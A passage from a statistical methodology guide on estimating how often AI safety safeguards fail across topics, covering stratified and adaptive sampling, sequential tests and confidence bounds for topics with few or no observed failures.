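A badly estimated σ can greatly increase the error. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested 19 question-answering systems, using human labels of whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They sorted the answers into ten strata by an automatic score and used the scores to set the number of human labels for each stratum. The mean squared error was lower than under proportional allocation for 13 systems and higher for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

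The largest improvement came from a system whose five lowest-scoring strata had no variation, so labels there were wasted. In the worst case, the automatic scorer was almost certain that the answers in the top stratum were supported, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, but people judged only 77% of its answers to be supported.

Liu, Zou and colleagues also artificially raised and lowered the scorers' confidence. Raising it increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, and lowering it reduced the error in 20. The researchers recommend starting with proportional allocation within strata. In safeguard testing, the equivalent mistake would be to test a topic too little because a classifier rates it as safe.

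Two further studies report gains from combining human labels with an automatic judge. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) used 568 conversations from R-Judge, a benchmark of safety risks in AI assistants, with five domains as strata. Neyman allocation with 100 human labels, plus a statistical correction based on the judge's verdicts, gave the narrowest valid confidence intervals of the methods they tried. Their three methods narrowed the intervals by 16% to 20%, so 100 labels gave the precision of 143 to 157. Much of this gain may come from the correction, since a version with uniform sampling also did well. Merad and colleagues advise having at least 50 labels per stratum for the usual intervals, but their own example averaged 20.

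In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), giving each stratum its own rate of human review reduced the number of reviews by at most 12.9%. This saving required the judge to be much more reliable in one stratum than in the other.

None of these tests closely resembles the example programme. Assistants posed a risk in about half of the R-Judge conversations, and when rates lie between 20% and 80%, σ varies only from 0.4 to 0.5, so Neyman allocation can help little. Safeguard failure rates can range from a fraction of a percent to 80%, so σ varies much more between topics. Neyman allocation can then help more, but wrong guesses about σ can also do more harm.

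A precise average may also be the wrong goal if the evaluator must make a decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can give few labels to the prompts that matter most for deciding about an update. In one example, it labels such a prompt about a sixth as often as another prompt. An evaluator who must decide whether any topic exceeds a tolerance should therefore set a minimum number of prompts for every topic and use Neyman allocation only for the rest. The evaluator can hold back some of the rest until the first results arrive. *TS-Neyman* (2026) automates this by updating its estimates of σ during the test.

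## Adaptive sampling: testing more where failures appear

An evaluator can hold back some prompts and use them on the topics where the first results look worst. Suppose the evaluator in the example programme has 1,000 prompts for group C, the 20 obscure topics. An even split of 50 per topic would produce about 200 refusal failures. The evaluator could instead send ten prompts on every topic and use the other 800 on the four topics with the most failures. Ten prompts are nearly always enough to tell a topic with an 80% failure rate from one with a 5% rate, so the four weak topics would get 200 extra prompts each. This would produce about 680 failures, 3.4 times as many as the even split.

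Dividing 680 failures by 1,000 prompts gives a failure rate of 68%, but the true rate for the group is 20%. The naive rate is 3.4 times the true rate because adaptive sampling found 3.4 times as many failures as uniform sampling would be expected to find with the same number of prompts.

Averaging the 20 topics' own failure rates removes this error, but the rate for a single topic can still be biased if its early results decide how many prompts it gets. Suppose an evaluator sends ten prompts on a topic with a 5% failure rate, stops if none of them fails, and otherwise sends 50 more. Over many repetitions of this test, the failure rate across all the prompts sent would average 2.5%. When none of the first ten prompts fails, the estimate stays at zero, but when any of them fails, the 50 further prompts tend to pull the estimate back down toward 5%. Testing more where failures appear can therefore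 raise the estimated overall rate and lower the estimate for a single topic. To avoid both errors, the evaluator has to decide before the test how results may change the sample, and use an estimator that accounts for those changes.

### A pilot followed by Neyman allocation

In the simplest adaptive design, the evaluator runs a small pilot, uses its failure rates to estimate σ in each stratum, and then allocates the main sample across strata using the Neyman formula. Economists use the same approach to decide how many people in an experiment receive a treatment and how many serve as controls. Yamin (2026) proves in *When and How to Pilot* that with any finite pilot, there is no limit to how much precision this rule can lose. If all the pilot results in a group are the same, the group's estimated variance is zero and the formula assigns that group no further observations.

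This is likely to happen when failures are rare. For an experiment with n observations, Yamin suggests using roughly n^(2/3) of them for a pilot. For 2,000 prompts that is about 159, or 53 for each of the three groups in the example programme. There is a 77% chance that group A's 53 prompts would show no failures. The formula would then assign all 1,841 remaining prompts to groups B and C, although group A accounts for 90% of requests and 54% of refusal failures. In about a quarter of pilots, neither group A nor group B would show any failures, and all the remaining prompts would go to group C, which accounts for 1% of requests.

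The same thing happens to single topics. With ten pilot prompts on each obscure topic, nine or ten of the sixteen topics with a 5% failure rate would typically show no failures and get no more prompts.

Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that using a small pilot to divide the main sample among groups can make the final estimate less precise than dividing it evenly, however large the main sample is. They warn against the method when the groups are about equally variable or when outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but influential. Rare failures are an extreme case. Kurtosis, a standard measure of heavy tails, is 3 for a normal distribution and about 198 for a failure that happens once in 200 prompts.

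In Yamin's simulations, based on four field experiments, the average loss with a pilot of 30 was infinite in six of nine settings. With an allocation that didn't use the pilot, the variance was at most 5.59% above the ideal.

### Protecting strata that show no failures

One remedy is a minimum allocation, which gives every stratum some main-sample prompts regardless of the pilot results. The method that Liu, Liu and colleagues tested on academic benchmarks guarantees each stratum at least one label, though testers can learn little about a safeguard from one prompt. Yamin argues that no single fixed minimum works well, because a high one wastes prompts after an informative pilot and a low one gives little protection after a misleading one.

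Another remedy is to smooth the variances by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each group's pilot results. No failures in 53 prompts then becomes one in 55, or 1.8%. The table shows the effect on a typical pilot.

| Group | Pilot failures in 53 prompts | Main sample, unsmoothed | Main sample, smoothed | Main sample if σ were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1,567 | 1,459 |
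| B | 1 | 1,383 | 220 | 290 |
| C | 11 | 458 | 54 | 92 |

With the smoothed allocation, the main sample alone would estimate the overall failure rate with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. Perfect allocation of all 2,000 prompts would give 0.18.

Yamin's own solution is to calculate a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and, when there are two groups, apply the Neyman formula to the midpoints. If 53 prompts without a failure gave an interval from 0 to 0.23, the midpoint would be about 0.11, reasonably close to group A's true value of 0.07. In a simulated stratified experiment with a pilot of 500, this approach achieved 47% of the possible gain in precision, and the unprotected formula achieved 31%.

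None of these remedies makes it safe to pool the pilot with the main sample, because the pilot results still affect how many prompts each stratum gets. The cleanest solution is to estimate failure rates from a fresh main sample and use the pilot only for planning. In the example programme, this leaves 159 prompts, or 8% of the budget, out of the estimate. An evaluator who needs to include them can combine the pilot and main-sample failure rates for each stratum using weights chosen in advance, such as 10% for the pilot and 90% for the main sample. This estimate is unbiased as long as every stratum gets some main-sample prompts.

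### Adaptive cluster sampling

A pilot treats each topic separately, but safeguards may fail on several related topics for the same reason, such as a gap in the safety training for one technical field. Ecologists often face similar clusters. In a survey of a rare bird, most sites have none, but where there is one bird, there are often others nearby. Thompson (1989) developed a sampling design for such populations in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*.

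The evaluator first decides which topics are neighbours, for example because they belong to the same specialist field. The relation has to work in both directions and must not depend on the test results. The evaluator also sets a condition for following up a topic, such as a failure rate above 10%. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw some topics at random and test them.
2. Whenever a topic meets the condition, test all its neighbours.
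3. Repeat this for any neighbour that meets the condition, and stop when no new topic does.

A network is a set of topics in which drawing any one leads to testing all the others. An edge unit is a topic that does not meet the condition but is a neighbour of one that does, and drawing it leads to no further tests. For the calculations, any topic that does not meet the condition counts as a network of one.

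Suppose the four weak topics in group C form a network with two edge topics, and the evaluator draws five of the 20 obscure topics at random. One is weak and the other four are ordinary topics outside the network's edge. The weak topic brings in its three partners and the two edge topics, so the evaluator tests ten topics in all. For simplicity, assume that each test reveals the topic's exact failure rate. The naive mean is:

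(4 × 80% + 6 × 5%) / 10 = 35%

Thompson's corrected estimator goes back to the five topics in the original draw. It replaces each one's failure rate with the average for its network, and ignores edge topics that were not in the draw:

(80% + 4 × 5%) / 5 = 20%

This is the true average for the 20 topics. The estimate will be off in some tests, but it is right on average because each network appears in the calculation in proportion to its size. The naive mean would average about 29% over all possible draws.

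Edge topics need special treatment because the evaluator cannot calculate their inclusion probabilities. An edge topic can enter the sample by being selected directly or through any network next to it, and the evaluator may not have discovered all of those networks. *Sampling designs for epidemic prevalence estimation* (2020) describes the same difficulty in contact tracing, where following the contacts of infected people finds more cases but also brings in uninfected people whose chance of inclusion is unknown.

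Thompson also adapts the Horvitz-Thompson estimator by dividing each topic's result by the chance of drawing at least one member of its network. For a network of m topics, when the evaluator draws n of N topics, this chance is:

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the four weak topics, the chance is 1 − 4,368/15,504, or about 72%. For an ordinary topic it is 25%. The two estimators compare as follows:

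| Weak topics in the draw | Probability | Using network averages | Using inclusion probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 47% | 20% | 26% |
| 2 | 22% | 35% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 50% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 65% | 23% |

Both estimators average 20%, with standard errors of 11.9 and 9.4 percentage points. But the original draw misses the weak topics 28% of the time. The evaluator then gets an estimate of 5% and cannot tell from the results that it is far too low. Drawing ten topics instead of five would reduce that risk to about 4%.

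The design tests about eight topics on average, and a simple random sample of eight would estimate the average failure rate more precisely, with a standard error of 8.4 points. Thompson shows that the version using network averages beats simple random sampling only if results vary enough within networks. In this example all four weak topics fail at the same rate, so once one has been tested, testing the other three adds nothing to the estimate. However, the adaptive design finds all four weak topics 72% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random sample of eight.

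In practice, the evaluator would have only a noisy estimate of each topic's failure rate. If each topic gets 20 prompts and four or more failures trigger a follow-up, an ordinary topic would get a needless follow-up about 1.6% of the time. The evaluator should keep such a result, because retesting only the surprising topics would bias the estimate again.

### Inverse sampling

An evaluator can also let failures determine the sample size by sending prompts on a topic until a chosen number of them fail, which statisticians call inverse sampling. If the evaluator stops at the third failure and it comes on the 21st prompt, the naive failure rate is 3/21, or 14%. The naive rate tends to be too high because the test always ends on a failure. For a topic with a true failure rate of 10%, tests that stop at the third failure would give an average naive rate of 13.9%.

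The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published an unbiased estimator in 1945. If the test stops at failure number r, after N prompts, the estimate is:

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

In the example, this is 2/20, or 10%. The formula works because it improves on a simpler estimate of the failure rate, the result of the first prompt alone, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. That estimate is crude but unbiased, because the evaluator always sends at least one prompt. Prompt 21 must be a failure, and the other two failures are equally likely to be anywhere among the first 20, so the chance that the first prompt was one of them is 2/20. Replacing the first prompt's result with this chance removes much of the noise without introducing bias.

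The method gives some control over the relative error, which is useful when the evaluator does not know whether a failure rate is 0.5% or 50%. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, reports that if testing stops at the r-th failure, and r is at least 3, the mean squared error divided by the square of the true rate is less than 1/(r − 2). Stopping at the tenth failure therefore keeps the root-mean-square error below about 35% of the true rate, while stopping at the third only keeps it below the true rate itself.

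Inverse sampling ends quickly on topics where the safeguard is weak and uses most of its prompts on the others. Finding three failures takes about four prompts on average at a failure rate of 80%, 60 at 5% and 600 at 0.5%. If the safeguard never fails on a topic, the test never ends. Chen (2008), in *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling*, therefore studies a version with a maximum sample size. If the test reaches the maximum before the required number of failures, the evaluator can use the ordinary failure rate, which is failures divided by prompts. The combined procedure is still unbiased, by the same argument about the first prompt.

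Testing each of the 20 obscure topics until its third failure, up to a maximum of 59 prompts, would take about 760 prompts on average instead of 1,180. However, this would give only a rough estimate of each weak topic's failure rate. About half the time, the first three prompts would all fail and the estimate would be 100%.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An evaluator may want to stop testing a topic as soon as its failure rate clearly exceeds a tolerance, but running an ordinary significance test after each prompt makes a false conclusion more likely. Suppose a topic's true failure rate is exactly 10%, and the test has a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the rate is higher. One check after 50 prompts keeps the risk within 5%. Checking after every prompt and stopping at the first significant result raises it to about 13.5% over 50 prompts, and it continues to grow with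 more prompts. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness because their guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen in advance.

Some statistical tests allow the results to be checked any number of times. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains these tests as bets against a hypothesis. The bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

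To test whether a topic's failure rate is at most 10%, the evaluator could start with $1 of imaginary money, multiply it by 5 after each failure and by 5/9 after each prompt that does not fail. If the failure rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is:

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1

If the rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1. In a game that is fair or unfavourable, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every prompt, stop when it reaches $20 and conclude that the failure rate exceeds 10%, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. On a weak topic, the total would reach $20 after about three prompts on average. To limit the risk of any false alarm across the 20 obscure topics to 5%, the evaluator could raise the target to $400, which would take about six prompts on a weak topic.

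Showing that a topic's failure rate is below the tolerance can take much longer. The evaluator could bet against a failure rate of 10% or more by halving the money after each failure and multiplying it by 19/18 otherwise. If the true rate were 5%, the money would take about 180 prompts on average to reach $20.

The observed failure rate is misleading when a test stops early. For example, a test that ends after two failures in two prompts gives a rate of 100%. It is better to report a confidence sequence, a range of plausible failure rates that the evaluator updates after each prompt. To find this range, the evaluator plays a separate betting game against each possible rate and keeps the rates against which the winnings are still below $20. With at least 95% probability, the range contains the true rate throughout the test.

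Guaranteeing a result for every topic takes many prompts if the evaluator also wants a precise overall rate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one confidence sequence for the overall average with an average of separate sequences for each stratum. With J equally important and equally variable strata, averaging the separate sequences gives an interval at least √J times as wide. For 20 topics, the interval is at least about 4.5 times as wide, and narrowing it to match the single sequence would take at least 20 times as many prompts. An evaluator who needs both kinds of result may use fewer prompts by running a pooled sequence for the overall rate alongside the topic tests.

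### Results on language models

Adaptive testing has been most successful at finding failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared strategies on 824 test trials, weighting each failure by its impact. With a budget of 50 trials, the best adaptive strategy found 86.1% of what perfect foresight could have found, while uniform allocation found 24.9%. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. With 700 trials, all four adaptive strategies found more than 99%, and the uniform and random ones found 81% to 82%. These figures measure discovery, not how accurately any strategy would estimate a failure rate.

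The evidence on estimation is more mixed. Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' records to predict which benchmark questions would be most informative, and built confidence sequences from the answers. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than their adaptive rules. They attribute this to errors in the predictions, which accumulate, and to concentrating on a few questions, which leaves the others with a tiny chance of selection. An answer to one of those other questions carries a huge weight, so the evaluator has to bet cautiously and the interval narrows slowly.

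A good design fixed in advance can also be hard to improve on. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) spent a budget of 1,100 outputs on 880 coding tasks by running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. They chose all the runs before seeing any results, and disagreements between the paired runs showed how much the results varied. Their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. They also proved that when repeated runs of each task always agree, using earlier results to choose later runs can narrow the worst-case interval by at most a constant factor, however large the test.

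Adaptive tests based on item response theory, a method from educational testing, choose questions to measure an underlying ability rather than to estimate a failure rate. Jo and Wilson (2026) note in *Position* that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability scores if they make their mistakes on different questions. An evaluator who needs to forecast incidents could not use such a score in place of a failure rate.

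### Using red-team search to guide a sample

Automated red teaming is adaptive testing without a sampling design, so its success rate does not estimate a topic's failure rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability".

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much a success rate can rise with extra attempts. They took 160 prompts from an earlier study, which had reported a 31% success rate for one of Meta's Llama 2 models with one answer per prompt. When they drew 50 answers per prompt, without any attack technique, at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. They also used a different grader and a setting that made the answers more random, so extra attempts may not explain the whole difference. Neither percentage gives the failure rate for requests on a topic, because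 the 160 prompts were not a random sample of such requests.

An evaluator can still use a search to decide where to sample more heavily. Suppose a red team finds failures on six of the 20 obscure topics, including all four weak ones. The evaluator then draws a fresh random sample of 100 prompts on each of those six topics and 20 on each of the other fourteen, or 880 in total. The expected number of failures is 344, so the unweighted rate is 39%. Giving the 20 topics equal weight brings the estimate back to 20%. If the red team's suspicions had been wrong, the estimate would have been less precise but still unbiased.

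The search can continue during the test if the evaluator chooses each topic at random and records its probability of selection. Hait multiplies each result by the topic's weight in the target population and divides it by the topic's current probability of selection. This keeps the estimate unbiased for the same reason as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The evaluator can change the probabilities after every prompt but must set them before seeing the next result. Every topic's probability must also stay far enough above zero that a single failure would not dominate the estimate.

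Similar methods work within a single answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs by shifting the sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem likely to become harmful. All the text still comes from the original model, so evaluators don't need to train another one. Angell and colleagues instead generate answers with a deliberately unsafe model and reweight them to match the original. Both methods estimate the risk for a given prompt, so the evaluator still has to choose prompts that represent the topic.

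The red team's prompts should stay out of the estimation sample. If the search kept only prompts that produced refusal failures, retesting them would give a failure rate near 100% for a model that always responds the same way to the same prompt. The prompts are still useful for checking whether a known failure has returned. If the search reveals a topic missing from the list, the evaluator should add it before drawing the estimation sample.

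## Confidence bounds for topics with few prompts or no failures

Some topics will show few failures or none, however the evaluator divides the prompts. If the safeguard holds on all 20 prompts about one obscure topic, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An upper bound gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

### Why the usual interval collapses

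Evaluators who report uncertainty mostly use the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. If k of n prompts fail, the observed rate p̂ is k/n and the 95% interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With no failures, p̂ and the margin of error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This implies that the safeguard never fails, which 20 refusals cannot prove. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found zero-width intervals on real benchmarks with 15 and 20 questions, along with others that extended below 0% or above 100%.

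When failures are rare, tests with few prompts often show no failures. On an obscure topic with a 5% failure rate, 36% of 20-prompt tests show none. The 95% Wald interval has zero width in those tests, so it contains the true rate in only about 64% of all 20-prompt tests on the topic. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results many times, has the same problem, because any resample of 20 refusals is another 20 refusals.

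### Three alternatives

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If a test produces k failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of k or more is 2.5%. If the prompts are independent, the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is.

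The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from the observed rate. It includes every p that satisfies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With no failures, the highest such rate is 1.96² / (n + 1.96²), which is 16% for 20 prompts.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which allows any failure rate but gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. After k failures in n prompts, the distribution becomes Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

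Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods for computing intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals had only 92.5% coverage. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95% at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. However, most of these simulations provide little evidence about rare failures. In the main experiment, the true rate was equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so only about one simulated model in 20 had a failure rate below 5%.

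*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses true rates as low as 2% to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The table shows the results for single pass rates and small samples.

| 95% interval | Average coverage | Coverage with 15 items | Worst coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18 points |
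| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 21 points |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23 points |

Wald's worst figure probably comes from very small samples at the most extreme rates. With ten prompts and a 2% failure rate, 82% of tests show no failures, and the Wald interval for each of those tests has zero width. Arawjo made Wilson the default, choosing it over Jeffreys mainly to keep the package's methods frequentist.

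Neither set of simulations settles which method is best for a clean test, meaning one with no failures. Both counted misses on either side of the interval, whereas an evaluator making a safety claim mainly cares about underestimating the failure rate. For such a claim the evaluator can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. This table compares one-sided 95% bounds:

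| Method | No failures in 20 prompts | No failures in 59 prompts | Chance that a topic at the 20-prompt bound shows no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Jeffreys | 9.0% | 3.2% | 15% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 4.4% | 8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 13.9% | 5.0% | 5% |

The last column should be no higher than 5%, and only Clopper-Pearson meets that limit. Wilson works well for describing a topic with several failures, but for a claim based on a clean test the evaluator should use the Clopper-Pearson bound, even though it is wider. The uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues recommend comes close. On a clean test, its bound is the same as Clopper-Pearson with one extra clean prompt, which is 13.3% for 20 prompts.

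### The zero-failure bound and the rule of three

For a clean test, the Clopper-Pearson bound has a simple formula. If the failure rate is p, one prompt produces no failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts produce none with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a safeguard has no failures on a topic, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9% with 20 prompts and 45% with five. A clean result on five prompts is therefore compatible with a safeguard that fails almost half the time. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 prompts.

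For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, and ln(0.05) is roughly −3, so the bound is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It gives 15% for 20 prompts and 5.1% for 59, slightly above the exact values. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), the classic discussion is a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Doctors face this problem when a treatment has caused no complications so far, and engineers face it when a component has never failed.

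Some software reports only two-sided intervals. For 20 prompts with no failures, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 16.8%, because the interval allots half of the 5% risk to the lower side. Either a one-sided or a two-sided bound is defensible, but an evaluator who switches between them can make one topic look safer than another with identical results.

A topic can easily produce a failure in testing even if its true failure rate is well below 5%. At a true rate of 1%, 59 prompts produce no failures only 55% of the time. The evaluator can make such a topic more likely to pass by using more prompts and allowing some failures. The bound stays at or below 5% with one failure in 93 prompts, two in 124 or four in 181. A topic with a 1% failure rate would pass the 181-prompt version about 96% of the time.

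The evaluator has to choose the number of prompts and the number of allowed failures before testing. Suppose they plan for 59 prompts with no failures, but see one failure and extend the test to 93 prompts in the hope that no more appear. Under this procedure, a topic with a 5% failure rate would pass about 7.5% of the time, above the intended limit of 5%.

### Bounds for many topics at once

Separate 95% bounds allow a 5% risk of error on each topic, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of topics. In the example programme, sixteen of the obscure topics have a failure rate of exactly 5%. If each gets 59 prompts, there is about a 55% chance that at least one shows no failures and the evaluator wrongly concludes that its rate is below 5%.

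The usual remedy is to make each bound stricter. For M joint statements with a total risk of α, the Bonferroni method allows each statement a risk of α/M. The Šidák method allows 1 − (1 − α)^(1/M), which is slightly more generous but requires independent results, as *Simultaneous testing of hypotheses and alternatives* (2025) sets out. For 20 topics and a total risk of 5%, the two values are 0.25% and 0.256%, so the choice hardly matters here. With Bonferroni, the bound for a clean topic is:

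1 − 0.0025^(1/n)

| Prompts per topic, all clean | Bound for one topic alone | Joint bound for 20 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 70% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 26% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| 117 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

With 59 prompts per topic, the evaluator can therefore say with joint 95% confidence only that each topic with no observed failures has a failure rate below 9.7%. Lowering this bound to 5% takes 117 prompts per topic, or 2,340 in all, which exceeds the example programme's budget. The number of prompts needed per topic grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of topics M, and reaches 149 for 100 topics.

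The evaluator needs no correction for multiple testing if they decide beforehand to make a single claim, that all 20 topics have failure rates below 5%, and to make it only if every topic passes its own test. If the claim is false, at least one topic has a failure rate of 5% or more, and the evaluator can make the claim only if that topic passes. The chance of that is at most 5%, and requiring the other 19 to pass cannot increase it. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives this proof for what is called an intersection-union test. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) attributes the result to the researcher having only one opportunity to reject the null hypothesis wrongly.

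By the same reasoning, the highest of the 20 uncorrected bounds is a valid 95% bound on the worst topic's failure rate. If all 20 topics have 59 prompts each and no failures, that bound is 5%. If one topic has a single failure, the bound rises to 7.8%.

The drawback is that a failure in one topic invalidates the claim for all of them. Even if the safeguard failed on only 0.1% of requests about each topic, there would be just a 31% chance of seeing no failures across all 1,180 prompts. In the example programme, the four weak topics would almost certainly show failures, and the evaluator would presumably still want to clear some of the others. That requires the stricter joint bounds, because the evaluator is using the results to choose which topics to make claims about.

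For topics with very little data, one bound for the whole group may be more useful than a wide bound for each topic. Turner and Grünwald recommend this in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) and construct confidence sequences for the smallest or largest effect across strata.

### Bounding the overall rate when some strata are clean

A stratum with no failures also distorts the interval for the weighted overall rate. The earlier design used 600 prompts on group A, 220 on group B and 59 on each obscure topic. If group A shows no failures, group B shows 4 and group C shows 236, the stratified estimate is 0.36% and the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0.50%. Group A contains 90% of requests but adds nothing to the standard error, so the bound is well below the true rate of 0.83%.

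The most cautious repair is to find an upper bound for each stratum and add them up, weighted by share. To keep the total risk at 5%, the evaluator can allow each of the three strata a third of it:

0.90 × 0.68% + 0.09 × 4.9% + 0.01 × 22.6% ≈ 1.28%

This bound holds even if the results were misleadingly good in all three strata at once, which is unlikely, so it is usually much too high. A less cautious approach adapts a method that the statistician Robert Newcombe published in 1998 for the difference between two rates. The evaluator takes the ordinary 95% upper bound U for each stratum, measures its distance from the observed rate, and combines the distances as if they were standard errors:

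estimate + √Σ(W × (U − p̂))² = 0.36% + √(0.45² + 0.21² + 0.02²)% ≈ 0.86%

This approximation doesn't guarantee that the error stays below 5%. Hait points to a method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) that is sharper than the cautious sum and still has a guarantee. To test a candidate overall rate, they consider every combination of stratum rates that would produce it, and combine the evidence from all strata against each combination. They reject the candidate only if they can reject every combination. Other papers cover special cases. For example, *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (2019) covers two strata.

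The gain is easiest to see when every stratum is clean. For a given combination of rates, the chance of this result is the product of (1 − p)^n over the strata. A combination stays plausible as long as that chance is at least 5%, which for small rates means approximately:

Σ n × p ≤ 3

The overall rate is Σ W × p. To make it as large as possible, we put the entire allowance of 3 into the stratum where each prompt stands for the largest share of requests, meaning the one with the highest W/n. The bound is therefore about:

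3 × (largest W/n)

Group A has the largest W/n in this design, so the bound is 3 × 0.90/600, or 0.45%. The cautious sum would be 0.78% for three strata, or 1.25% if the evaluator treated each obscure topic as a separate stratum.

Under this formula, oversampling obscure topics loosens the bound on the overall failure rate. If the evaluator divided 2,000 prompts in proportion to the shares, W/n would be 1/2,000 for every topic, and a test with no failures would bound the overall rate at 0.15%. Sending 59 prompts on each obscure topic triples that bound.

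An evaluator who plans to publish the cautious sum should divide the budget differently again. Hait derives a general rule from how fast each stratum's interval narrows as its number of prompts, n, grows. If the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and all prompts cost the same, the best allocation is proportional to (W × σ)^(2/3). Bounds from tests with no failures shrink faster, in proportion to 1/n. The best allocation is then proportional to √W, which is the power allocation with q = 1/2.

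### How far a clean test should shift belief

Kaur starts from the same zero-failure formula but asks how strongly a result with no failures favours one failure rate over another. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model is risky and fails at a rate p with the hypothesis that it is acceptable and fails at half that rate. The second rate is set at half the first because a 50% reduction is the improvement most commonly claimed in safety reports.

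An evaluator begins with some odds that the model is risky. The result multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean test with n prompts, this is:

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

With p = 0.1% and 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability that the model is risky from 50% to about 44%. As p gets smaller, the ratio approaches 1, because both models would nearly always pass.

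Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to shift the odds by a given factor. This number is roughly the logarithm of the factor, divided by p/2. Kaur compares it with a simpler standard, the number of prompts needed to keep a risky model's chance of passing below 5%.

| What a clean test should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a risky model pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
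| Shift the odds twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The first standard is weaker than it sounds. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass a 299-prompt test 5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate would pass 22% of the time. A clean result therefore shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5, not the 20 that the 5% figure alone might suggest. Similarly, 59 clean prompts on an obscure topic shift the odds between failure rates of 5% and 2.5% by about the same factor.

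The shift in odds that an evaluator needs depends on the stakes. If releasing a risky model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the evaluator starts with even odds, the result has to shift them by a factor of 100. This would take 915 prompts for a failure rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%, which is close to the 100,000 that Kaur takes as a feasible maximum. Even with 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures cannot shift the odds twofold if the failure rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur does not claim that any particular hazard is this rare, but argues that if one is, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

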